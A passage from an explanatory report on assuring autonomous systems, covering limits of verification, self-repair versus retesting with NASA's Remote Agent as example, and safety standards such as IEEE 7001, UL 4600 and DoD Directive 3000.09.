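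Sparrow and colleagues are less optimistic about how much of a modern system engineers can analyse this way. Some systems choose actions through trained networks and feedback loops that nobody can follow as a sequence of logical steps. A verified agent could still use such a network's output, but the proof would not show that the network had recognised a pedestrian. Self-certification can therefore establish less when fewer of the dangerous errors occur in the part that engineers can verify.

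Assurance also depends on whether the system can tell when it has reached its limits. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning operators when conditions approach the limits of what the system was designed for, but note that these limits could be difficult to detect. They describe checking that designers have defined the limits correctly as an open research question. If the approved limits omit a danger, such as ice on the propellers, the system needs a separate monitor that can detect it.

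### Repairs that need new evidence

A system that changes itself is no longer exactly the system that people tested, so rapid self-improvement conflicts with the need for assurance. Remote Agent's developers faced this problem even though people made the changes. From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed change to the software, including bug fixes. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. As the flight approached, the team had less time to test a modified version, so it often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the conditions that would trigger it.

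The managers who refused the deadlock patch applied the same reasoning. They had a correct explanation of the fault and a repair based on it, but they lacked evidence that the repair would not cause new problems. A machine that diagnosed and rewrote its own code would have the same difficulty, possibly many times a day.

Developers can test some repairs in advance. When Remote Agent switched to another set of thrusters, it used a response that its model already contained. The search drone could choose among three tested flight modes after diagnosing a fault. A wrong diagnosis might lead it to choose the wrong mode, but that mode would still have been tested.

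Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting systems continue to learn after release but preventing them from acting on what they have learned until people have examined it. An explanation could help reviewers identify what changed and which tests to repeat. The review would slow improvement, so a developer who claims that a system improves rapidly should count the time needed for retesting.

### What standards require

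In 2018, Fisher and colleagues found that safety standards generally ignored autonomy. The exceptions included a British guide to the ethical design of robots and a set of standards that the engineering body IEEE was still developing.

IEEE published standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, in 2021. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At the higher levels for users, a system has to explain its recent behaviour on request. The standard specifies what people should be able to find out about a system, but not how often the system must succeed.

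UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires developers to present a safety case, an assurance case that supports claims about safety with argument and evidence, and to keep collecting evidence after release. A self-explanation could be part of that evidence, but developers would have to justify relying on it.

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended against opponents who adapt. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that give them feedback on the system's status. A status display could satisfy the feedback requirement without explaining why the weapon chose a particular action.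 Even if the system fully explained its choices, developers would still have to meet the testing requirements.
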